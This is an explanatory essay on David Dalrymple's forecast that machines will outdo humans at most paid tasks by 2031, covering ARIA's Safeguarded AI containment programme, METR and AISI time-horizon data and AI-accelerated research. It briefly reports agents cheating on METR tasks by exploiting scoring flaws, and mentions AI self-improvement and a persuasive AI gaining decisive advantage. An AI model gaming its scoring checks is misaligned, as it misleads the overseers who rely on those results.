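# David Dalrymple's forecast that machines will do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than humans within five years

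## What Dalrymple said and what his forecast claims

On 4 January 2026 The Guardian published an interview with David Dalrymple, who was then running a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. He told the newspaper that the world might not have time to prepare for the risks of the most advanced systems. He said it was "not science fiction" to expect that within five years machines would do most economically valuable tasks better than people and for less money. Other news outlets repeated the remark, and some stated it more firmly than he had.

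Several terms recur in the debate over this forecast. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. "General" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and summarise a medical paper. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's files, and takes many steps by itself to complete its work. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A task is one part of a job. For example, a bookkeeper's tasks include reconciling accounts, chasing late invoices and explaining the figures to the owner. Dalrymple spoke of tasks, and the bookkeeper's job could still exist even if machines took over most of what the bookkeeper does today.

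### Dalrymple and the Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple often goes by the name davidad. His curriculum vitae lists degrees in mathematics and computer science from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and a master's from MIT at 16, which made him the youngest person ever to receive a graduate degree there. He spent three summers as an intern at the company of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist. He later began doctorates at MIT and Harvard but finished neither, worked as a senior software engineer at Twitter, and co-invented Filecoin, a cryptocurrency. From 2021 to 2023 he was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked on AI and moral philosophy before turning to safety engineering. His expertise is in software, mathematics and neuroscience, not labour economics, though his forecast covers the whole economy.

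ARIA, which he joined in 2023, is a public funder of speculative research. Parliament created it, and ARIA says the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors it. ARIA's programme directors typically serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, and have wide freedom to start and stop projects.

Dalrymple's £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, originally aimed to build what ARIA called a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would find and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents. The method was formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or system meets a written specification. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the technology podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple later compared the idea to handling uranium. Engineers would put an unsafe AI inside a containment vessel and let out only products, such as software, that came with a proof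 of good behaviour.

In spring 2026 Dalrymple became the programme's technical advisor and handed over its leadership to Nora Ammann, who had helped to shape it from the start. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) puts his tenure at almost three years, which is about how long ARIA directors normally stay.

### The wording of the interview

NDTV's *AI Advancing Too Fast?* quotes Dalrymple at length. He began by saying he was worried about systems that could "perform all of the functions that humans perform", only better. He said such systems would outcompete people in every domain that people need to dominate to keep control of their civilisation. He made the forecast while explaining why time was short. Progress was very fast, he said, and safety work might not get ahead of it. He added that "it's not science fiction to project" that within five years machines would be able to do most economically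 valuable tasks at "a higher level of quality and lower cost" than people.

Taken literally, calling a projection "not science fiction" means that a serious person could make it. Someone who gave the outcome one chance in five could say that sincerely, and so could someone who thought it nearly certain. Dalrymple gave no probability for the five-year forecast, although he readily gives them on other subjects. In a dialogue with tutor vals published in January 2026 on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, he put the chance that AI development ends badly at 5 to 8 per cent. That same month, in *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, he and Alfour considered an AI that could talk nine people in ten into almost anything within five minutes, and Dalrymple gave a 20 to 60 per cent chance that such a system would hold a decisive strategic advantage. He told The Guardian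 flatly that humans "will be outcompeted", which suggests that he thought the five-year forecast more likely than not, but this is an inference from his tone. Without a stated probability, the forecast will be hard to score afterwards.

Some coverage dropped Dalrymple's hedge. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), published the next day, reported him as cautioning that machines "will likely" perform most such tasks within five years, which turns a defensible projection into a probability above one half. The Tribune's *What the UK-based researcher is warning about AI in about 5 years* omitted the condition about cost and replaced "tasks" with "work". It also credited Dalrymple with the claim that some AI skills double every eight months. NDTV attributes that figure to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Dalrymple did not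 offer the doubling rate as his reason for the forecast, though it may well support his case.

The five years, counted from the interview, end in early January 2031. The forecast could come true sooner, but it can't fail until that date.

In the same interview, Dalrymple made a shorter-term forecast that AI systems would be able to automate a full day of research and development work by late 2026. The Tribune links this to a feedback loop in which AI that can do research helps to design better AI, and so speeds up its own improvement. The forecast could mean two quite different things. An agent might complete, without help, a single assignment that would take a human expert a day, or it might do everything a researcher does in a day, including deciding which problem to work on. The first is much easier to test and to achieve. Late 2026 has now arrived, so the forecast gives an early check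 on his judgement, though a limited one, because success at a day of programming research would not show that machines can do jobs such as nursing or roofing.

### The reasons he has given

Dalrymple set out his evidence most clearly five weeks before the Guardian interview, when ARIA asked him why his programme was changing course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected models to be by then. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, had found the same thing. He stressed that he had changed his mind because of a run of four or five models, not one impressive release.

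Dalrymple's expectations changed how ARIA spent its money. ARIA had invited organisations to bid, by 1 October 2025, for a single £18 million grant to carry out the programme's machine learning research. It had already offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the bidders, because the winner would have built AI capabilities that he now expected general models to acquire soon anyway. He had not thought of abandoning the selection so late, but when ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they should not simply stop, he agreed, and the chief executive approved. The agency instead put its effort into a broader set of tools for mathematical proof, which it expected AI agents to use.

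In 2026, ARIA moved further from its original plan by dropping a planned funding call for applications in physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that frontier AI had advanced faster than the agency projected. The agency is instead backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

These decisions are good evidence that Dalrymple meant what he said. He gave up a central piece of his own programme because he believed that the next general models would make it redundant. They are weaker evidence for the forecast, because the capabilities in question were narrow. The grant would have paid for AI that writes mathematical models, specifications and proofs. A computer can check a proof in seconds, and developers need this kind of quick, automatic checking to train a model by trial and error. Most paid work can't be checked this way; for example, it can take months to learn whether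 a manager hired the right person.

In July 2026 Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that roughly 5 to 12 per cent of GDP comes from tasks for which someone could write a specification with exactly one correct answer. Proof could settle whether a machine had done these tasks correctly. Computers can check a wider range of tasks than this, since many different programs may pass the same test. Even so, if his estimate is anywhere near right, machines cannot do "most" economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than humans through provable work alone. They would also have to outperform humans at a great deal of work where people disagree about what a good result looks like.

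In 2022, when Dalrymple drafted the plan that became Safeguarded AI, he expected the research to take five to ten years. Others thought this absurdly short, and he recalls one critic, Connor Leahy, estimating 30 to 60 years. By July 2026 he thought his own range, which ends in 2032, was too slow, because the tools would have to be ready already for the plan to keep a dangerous superintelligence from being deployed. In the same conversation he said that transformative capability "on a catastrophic scale" was at least a year away, and that AI might take over much of the research into making AI safe before the end of 2026.

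In his January dialogues, Dalrymple added self-improvement as a mechanism. He told tutor vals that AI systems had been improving their own training data since 2024 and were starting to improve their own algorithms. He told Gabriel Alfour, a critic of his optimism about AI's values, that this self-improvement was gradual. He also told Alfour that he had foreseen a speed-up in AI capabilities during 2024 based on "vibes", and that measurements later confirmed it. This is a fair point in his favour, though it rests on his own account of a single prediction.

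His stated case consists of a year of upward surprises, METR's agreement, and an early form of AI improving AI. He has not published an argument that extends this case to most of the economy. Readers usually fill the gap by assuming that the trend in software will continue, that skill at software will spread to other work, and that firms will buy whatever is cheaper. He came close to stating the last assumption in July, when he said agents might spread widely because of how much they can do "per minute or per dollar". The forecast depends most on the second assumption, which so far has the least support.

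### What counts as an economically valuable task

On the plainest reading, an economically valuable task is work that someone does for pay. This excludes housework and unpaid care, which take up an enormous amount of human time, but includes physical work. Dalrymple didn't limit his claim to work done at a screen, and he said "machines", which includes robots.

His phrase resembles an older one. In its 2018 charter OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dalrymple's forecast requires less autonomy, so a thousand specialised systems, each supervised by a person, might together satisfy it. But it is stricter about price and use. If a model outperformed every lawyer and accountant in the country but cost ten times their fees, so that nobody used it, it could still meet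 OpenAI's definition but would not help fulfil Dalrymple's forecast.

OpenAI has since tried to turn the phrase into a measurement. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark covering 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Its tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, and they cover most of the work activities that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for those occupations. They are far closer to paid work than a mathematics exam is. But a score on such a benchmark is a share of its tasks, and converting that into a share of the economy requires deciding how much each task should count.

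### Most of what?

That decision can reverse the verdict. Imagine a small economy with five groups of tasks and the following made-up shares.

| Task group | Share of distinct tasks | Share of hours worked | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, forms and routine letters | 30% | 15% | 12% |
| Software, analysis and design | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Managing, negotiating and advising | 15% | 15% | 28% |
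| Care and teaching in person | 12% | 25% | 18% |
| Building, driving, cooking and cleaning | 18% | 35% | 22% |

If machines became better and cheaper than humans only at the paperwork, software and analysis, they would lead in 55 per cent of distinct tasks, and the forecast would be true by a simple count. But those tasks account for only 25 per cent of hours and 32 per cent of wages, so the forecast would clearly be false by either of those measures.

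If machines also learned to manage, negotiate and advise, their share of wages would rise to 60 per cent, because this work pays well, but their share of hours would still be only 40 per cent. If they had learned the manual work instead, they would have 60 per cent of hours and 54 per cent of wages, a majority on every measure. An AI that does office work and a robot that does construction work would change the lives of very different people, and "most" could describe either.

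Wages are probably the best single weight, since Dalrymple spoke of economic value, but they need a fixed date. In the second case above, suppose machines do their 60 per cent of the work for a tenth of the old price. Out of every £100 that employers used to spend, that work now costs £6 and the rest still costs £40. If the amount of work stays the same, machines account for £6 out of £46, or 13 per cent of spending, although they do most of what people were once paid to do. Weights based on current spending would hide this change. Weights from January 2026, when he made the forecast, avoid the problem.

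They also settle whether new kinds of work count. Most Americans farmed in 1800 and hardly any do now, so machines long ago took over most of the tasks of that economy, and people found other paid work. The same could happen again by 2031. The forecast would then hold for the tasks people did for pay in January 2026 but not for a newer list.

### How far screen work could reach

Today's frontier models work mainly through a screen. *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020), by the University of Chicago economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, gives a rough measure of how much of the economy consists of work done that way, although they wrote it early in the pandemic for a different purpose. They used surveys of what each occupation involves to sort US jobs, and classed an occupation as impossible to do from home if, for example, its workers mostly had to operate vehicles, handle heavy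 equipment or spend their days outdoors. They estimated that people could do 37 per cent of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46 per cent of all wages.

An AI that could do all of those remote jobs and nothing else would therefore cover just under half the wage bill and well under half of all jobs. But other jobs also include tasks that AI might do, such as nurses writing up notes and electricians preparing quotes. If pay is spread evenly over a worker's time, AI would need to cover only about 7 per cent of the wage bill for other jobs (4 points out of 54) to reach half of all wages. This assumes that AI does all the work in every remote job. If it does only four-fifths of that work, its share falls to about 37 per cent of wages, and it then needs to cover roughly a quarter of the wage bill for other jobs.

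The estimate is also a generous guide to what AI can do. A teacher or a therapist can work over a video link, as many did in 2020, but pupils and patients may still want a person at the other end. The estimate also describes a rich country. Dingel and Neiman found that people can do a smaller share of jobs at home in poorer economies, so the forecast depends more on robots if it covers the whole world than if it covers only the United States.

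### Better, cheaper and actually in use

Whether a machine's work is of "higher quality" depends on which human it is compared with. Beating the average worker in a field is easier than beating the person a demanding client would hire, and most buyers can choose whom they hire. Averages also hide rare but serious errors. A machine that prepares better accounts than a human 999 times and invents a subsidiary on the thousandth may score well in a trial and still be too unreliable to use. In January 2026 Dalrymple agreed with Alfour that nobody should yet trust these systems with critical tasks, because "they still often make mistakes".

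The cost of using AI includes checking its work and redoing what fails, as well as running the model. Suppose a person charges £200 for a report, an AI draft costs £2, and an expert's time to check it costs £25. If the draft fails, the person writes the report from scratch. The average cost is then £27 plus £200 multiplied by the failure rate, so the AI saves money if more than 13.5 per cent of its drafts pass. If the checker has to redo most of the analysis, at a cost of £150, the break-even success rate rises to 76 per cent, even with the same model at the same price. AI can therefore save money on work that is quick to check long before it does on work that calls for judgement. These figures assume that the checker catches every error, and any that are missed would add to the cost. Wages also matter, since a machine that undercuts a consultant in London may not undercut one in Lagos.

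Dalrymple forecast that the tasks "will be performed" by machines, which is a claim about what employers and customers will have handed over by 2031. When he described the systems that worried him, he spoke of what they "can perform", which is a claim about capability. Someone talking to a reporter may not have weighed the difference, and it is quite possible that he mainly had capability in mind. But machines can become capable of a task years before people hand it over to them. In the small economy used earlier, machines are better and cheaper at 60 per cent of the work by wages. If employers have handed over half of the paperwork, half of the software and analysis, and a quarter of the managing and advising, machines perform only 23 per cent. Laws that require a licensed human's signature, old computer systems, customers' habits and caution could keep the figure there for some time.

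A task counts towards the forecast only if machines do it better than humans, do it more cheaply, and are actually used for it. If each condition held for 80 per cent of the economy, independently of the others, all three would hold for only 51 per cent. In practice the conditions overlap, because people adopt what is good and cheap. But firms often buy a cheap product that is slightly worse, so widespread use of AI would not by itself show that Dalrymple was right.

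### What the evidence would have to show

A trial of AI on paid work bears directly on the forecast if it compares the machine with the worker a buyer would otherwise have hired, uses assignments as long and messy as real ones, and includes checking and repairs in the price. Progress in software and mathematics is weaker evidence, unless something else shows that AI is also improving, with a lag, at work that can't be checked quickly. On the capability reading, machines must pass such comparisons on tasks that made up more than half of the wage bill in January 2026. That would require either success at nearly all screen work and part of all other work, or a sudden advance in robotics. On the literal reading, employers must also have handed that work over to machines.

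None of this has to be true yet. The test in December 2026 is whether the present level and rate of change could plausibly lead there in the remaining 49 months. If machines already did 5 per cent of the work, measured by those wages, their share would have to double about every 15 months to reach half in time. From 1 per cent, it would have to double about every nine months.

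## How fast the length of tasks AI can finish is growing

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. Task length is the time a human expert would need. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the agent itself works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

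The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and the growth seems to have sped up. If that growth continued until 2031, agents would be able to finish software projects that take a person several years, and perhaps several lifetimes. Dalrymple relied on METR's findings when he explained why his programme was changing direction. But METR measures a much narrower range of work than his forecast covers.

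### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first assembles a set of tasks. In early 2026 it had 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. A typical instruction is to implement a function or train a classifier, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley.

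METR then measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. According to the blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR paid extra for speed or success in the original study and counted anyone still working after eight hours as having failed. About four people usually attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than an ordinary average would. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

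Next, METR runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and correct the scores.

Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the agent's results. The curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of task length counts as one equal step. In notation adapted from *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), the curve is:

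ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, p is the agent's chance of success, h is its 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half.

Suppose a hypothetical agent has a 50 per cent horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than four hours, so the right-hand side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which gives a 77 per cent chance of success. On a 16-hour task the chance is 23 per cent. At the 80 per cent horizon, p is 0.8 and the left-hand side is about 1.39, so the task must be 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, or about 48 minutes. The 99 per cent horizon is just over one minute.

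METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons. To measure them, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to those it publishes. Still, the same agent can have a horizon of about a minute, 48 minutes or four hours, depending on how often its employer can tolerate failure.

A model with a 50 per cent success rate may succeed at some tasks every time and fail at others every time. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across the whole dataset. When an AI repeated a task several times, it got the same result every time in 83 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 per cent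 expected if the runs were independent. A firm that learns which tasks a model handles reliably can hand those over and keep the rest, but rerunning an agent on a task it always fails adds cost without improving the result.

### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50 per cent horizon of two seconds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of 50 minutes. An exponential curve fitted the results much better than a straight line.

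In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives its doubling times for both sets.

| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019, original tasks | 196 days (METR rounds this to seven months) | 162 to 223 days |
| Models since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 129 to 211 days |
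| Models since 2023, enlarged set | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107 to 161 days |
| Models since 2024, enlarged set | 89 days | none given |

Part of this apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. On the enlarged set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, so growth between them looked faster. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones. The original tasks also gave a shorter doubling time for models since 2023 than for the whole period, but the uncertainty intervals of the two estimates overlap so much that the difference could be noise.

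As the models improved, their horizons became harder to measure precisely. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, at five hours and 20 minutes, with an interval from just under three hours to about twelve. By early March 2026, it had estimated the next version, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

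The problem was a shortage of long tasks. If an agent succeeds at nearly everything, we can't tell from its results where it would start to fail, and even the enlarged set was nearly saturated by February, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more. It used estimates for the other 26, or 84 per cent, whereas only 29 per cent of the times across all 228 tasks were experts' estimates. The long tasks, which matter most for the newest models, therefore relied most on estimates.

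METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. METR had added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

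Dalrymple also forecast that AI would be able to automate a full day of research and development work by late 2026. If he meant a single self-contained assignment that takes an expert a day, then on these results he was right, at least for software and at a 50 per cent success rate. Whether he was right at 80 per cent depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With the slope from the invented example, a 40-hour horizon at 50 per cent becomes about eight hours at 80 per cent, which is only just enough. If he meant everything a researcher does in a day, the time horizon cannot be used to test his forecast.

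### The AI Security Institute's figures

The Guardian's article supported Dalrymple's warning with three findings from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025. Performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, models completed apprentice-level tasks in half of their attempts, and they could finish tasks that take a human expert over an hour. These findings describe cybersecurity and software, not work in general.

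The eight-month doubling time is for cybersecurity. The report's summary says "some areas", but the result is about the length of hacking and security tasks that models can complete unaided with a 50% success rate. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by the middle of 2025. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated the claim more narrowly than the summary, limiting it to "some cyber tasks".

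The apprentice-level tasks, also in cybersecurity, suit someone with less than a year of experience. Models completed 50 per cent of them on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. The tasks that take over an hour were well-defined software tasks. Models finished more than 40 per cent of these by mid-2025, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023, so models that "can complete" them still failed more often than they succeeded.

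A newspaper reader could easily mistake these figures for evidence about jobs in general. AISI did say that doubling times were similar in other fields, but it relied on METR for this, and its examples were mathematics, using a computer by sight and competitive programming.

The eight-month figure soon went out of date. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can finish had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, this time at 80 per cent reliability. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did considerably better than either trend implied. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, despite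 a limit on how much text each model could process per task. AISI set the limit to keep results comparable over time. Without it, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

AISI's measurements share some of METR's weaknesses. AISI has only those six long tasks and relies on experts' estimates for most of its task lengths. But it uses its own tasks and found almost the same growth rate as METR. AISI calculates that METR's data give a doubling time of 4.2 months for the same reliability and period.

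### How far to trust the trend

For its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, letting the data determine how human time relates to difficulty instead of imposing a straight line. The relationship was close to straight overall, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person 25 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take three minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

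By all 12 measures they used, their method predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did. The two methods differ most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of which date from the GPT-4 era, and nearly agree for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and these estimates, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's horizons. So METR's chart seems to track a real improvement in the models, even where its conversion into minutes is inaccurate.

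The critique matters more for the future than for the past, because the straight line may not continue for tasks that last a month or a year. The horizon could jump with little improvement in the models if month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones. It could also stall while the models keep improving, if the month-long tasks are far more difficult.

Errors in the human times matter less for the growth rate than for the horizons themselves. If METR's experts had all taken twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. A consistent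 error as large as the typical difference between experts would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest experts, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and recent growth look slower than it was.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one error in METR's curve-fitting lowered the newest models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on older ones. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, a 20 per cent reduction amounts to about six weeks of progress, and an error of a factor of 2.3 to about five months.

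The best evidence for the faster trend comes from results since January. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in late 2025. Doubling every seven months would raise that to about 17.5 hours a year later, while doubling every 4.3 months would raise it to about 37 hours. METR's November figure of about a working week is much closer to the second projection, although METR had changed its tasks again in the meantime. AISI's work on cybersecurity also supports the faster trend.

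Growth could slow down. The faster period began around when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Companies train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training rewards those that pass a check. If some of the extra speed came from quickly scaling up this training from a low starting point, that part can't last indefinitely, because the computing bill would soon become too large. METR had seen no evidence of a slowdown when it last addressed the question on its time horizon page, in the first half of 2026.

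### Extending the trend to 2031

The 50 per cent horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026, roughly 50 months before the end of Dalrymple's five years. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would double almost 14 times in that period, growing about 15,000-fold to around 300 work-years of 2,000 hours each. If it doubled every seven months, it would double about seven times and reach nearly three work-years.

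The projection depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting point. If the true horizon today were 17 hours instead of 40, the faster projection would fall from 300 work-years to about 130, and it would reach 300 about four months later. METR's January interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives projections from about 14 to 380 work-years.

It is also unclear what a horizon of 300 work-years would mean. METR counts only coherent tasks that nobody could easily split into independent parts, so a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks. Projects that need centuries of labour are done by teams, and METR couldn't time one expert doing such a project alone. Even a three-year task would take too long to time, so well before 2031 METR would have to rely entirely on estimates or measure something else. The faster projection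 is best read as meaning that task length would no longer limit what AI could do in software.

### Why a long horizon is not enough

Most paid tasks take less than a working week. A bookkeeper can often reconcile a month's accounts in a day or two, and an electrician may need half an hour to write a quote. If length were the only obstacle, machines could already do most of the work that people do on a screen. Most of the other obstacles are absent from METR's tasks, and METR has pointed to several of them.

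METR designs its tasks so that a newcomer can do them, and compares its human experts to new hires or freelance contractors. An employee who already knows a company's software, customers and history might finish the same task much faster. A task that takes METR's experts 40 hours may therefore represent much less than a week of work for the employee a machine would have to replace.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. Software can also pass all its tests and still be so badly organised that no team would want to maintain it. In later work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

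An agent that barely passes one of these tasks gets the same score as one that produces excellent work, so even a very long horizon would not show that machines work to a higher standard than people, as Dalrymple's forecast requires. The horizon is also based on a 50 per cent success rate, and most employers would not keep a professional who failed half the time. However, METR's human experts sometimes fail too, and METR leaves those attempts out. ErnestScribbler took them into account and found that the AI horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent. The horizon also leaves out price, so it cannot show whether machines would do the work more cheaply.

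The largest gap is between software and everything else. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Suppose that AI's horizon for some kind of office work is 1,000 times shorter than for software, at about two and a half minutes. That horizon would have to double about ten times to reach 40 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will get there in late 2029, more than a year before Dalrymple's deadline, but if it doubles every seven months, it will get there in the autumn of 2032, well after it. The growth rate hardly matters for software, where both rates lead to very long horizons, but it could determine whether the forecast is right for work in which AI is far behind.

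This calculation assumes that AI improves at other work as quickly as it does at software. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but many of the tasks it used are also done on a computer and have answers that are easy to check. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR applied its time-horizon method to questions about videos, the time a person needed poorly predicted whether AI would succeed. The same was true in a separate study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields a time horizon may not mean much, and robotics may need a different measure.

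Progress may also be slower outside software and mathematics, because reinforcement learning depends on the quick, automatic checks that most paid work lacks. METR's November update included a few tasks that are hard to check. In one, AI models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons also look much shorter on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

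## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Dalrymple expected that in late 2026 AI would automate a full day of AI researchers' research and development work, and so speed up its own improvement. If that happens, AI will be able to get further by 2031 than the growth rates of recent years suggest. There is now fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up research at one leading company, though much of that evidence is secret. But researchers still can't rely on AI to do a day of their ordinary work without help.

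### How AI could speed up its own progress

AI companies improve their models partly by training them with more computing power, and partly by finding methods that get more out of the same computing power. To find a better method, a researcher thinks of an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment and decides what to try next. AI that does some of these steps lets the researcher find improvements sooner, and the improved model may then do more of the steps.

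Progress can slow down even when AI speeds up research, if each improvement needs much more research than the last. Suppose that one improvement takes 12 months to find, and that each improvement makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each needs 1.2 times as much research as the last, because the easy ideas have gone, the next will take 9.6 months and the one after that 7.7 months. If each needs 1.8 times as much, the next will take 14.4 months.

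Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI that writes code faster does not give them more of it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, ten times as much labour makes the search for better methods only about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of ten). However, companies keep buying more computing power. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimates the growth at about threefold a year.

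Slow experiments also limit the speedup. If 30 per cent of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs that nobody can shorten, doing everything else instantly would make the project only 3.3 times as fast. Poor research judgement makes both problems worse, because an AI that picks the wrong experiments wastes computing power and time.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's study of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic paid METR nothing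 but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models. It did not ask to try those models itself, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls this range a confidence interval, but it comes from the team's judgement, not a statistical test.

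The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

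METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been understated, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The newer, unreleased models support the higher figure because they make a lasting change in the trend more plausible. Mowshowitz points out that, from the released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos models, and then continued at the old rate.

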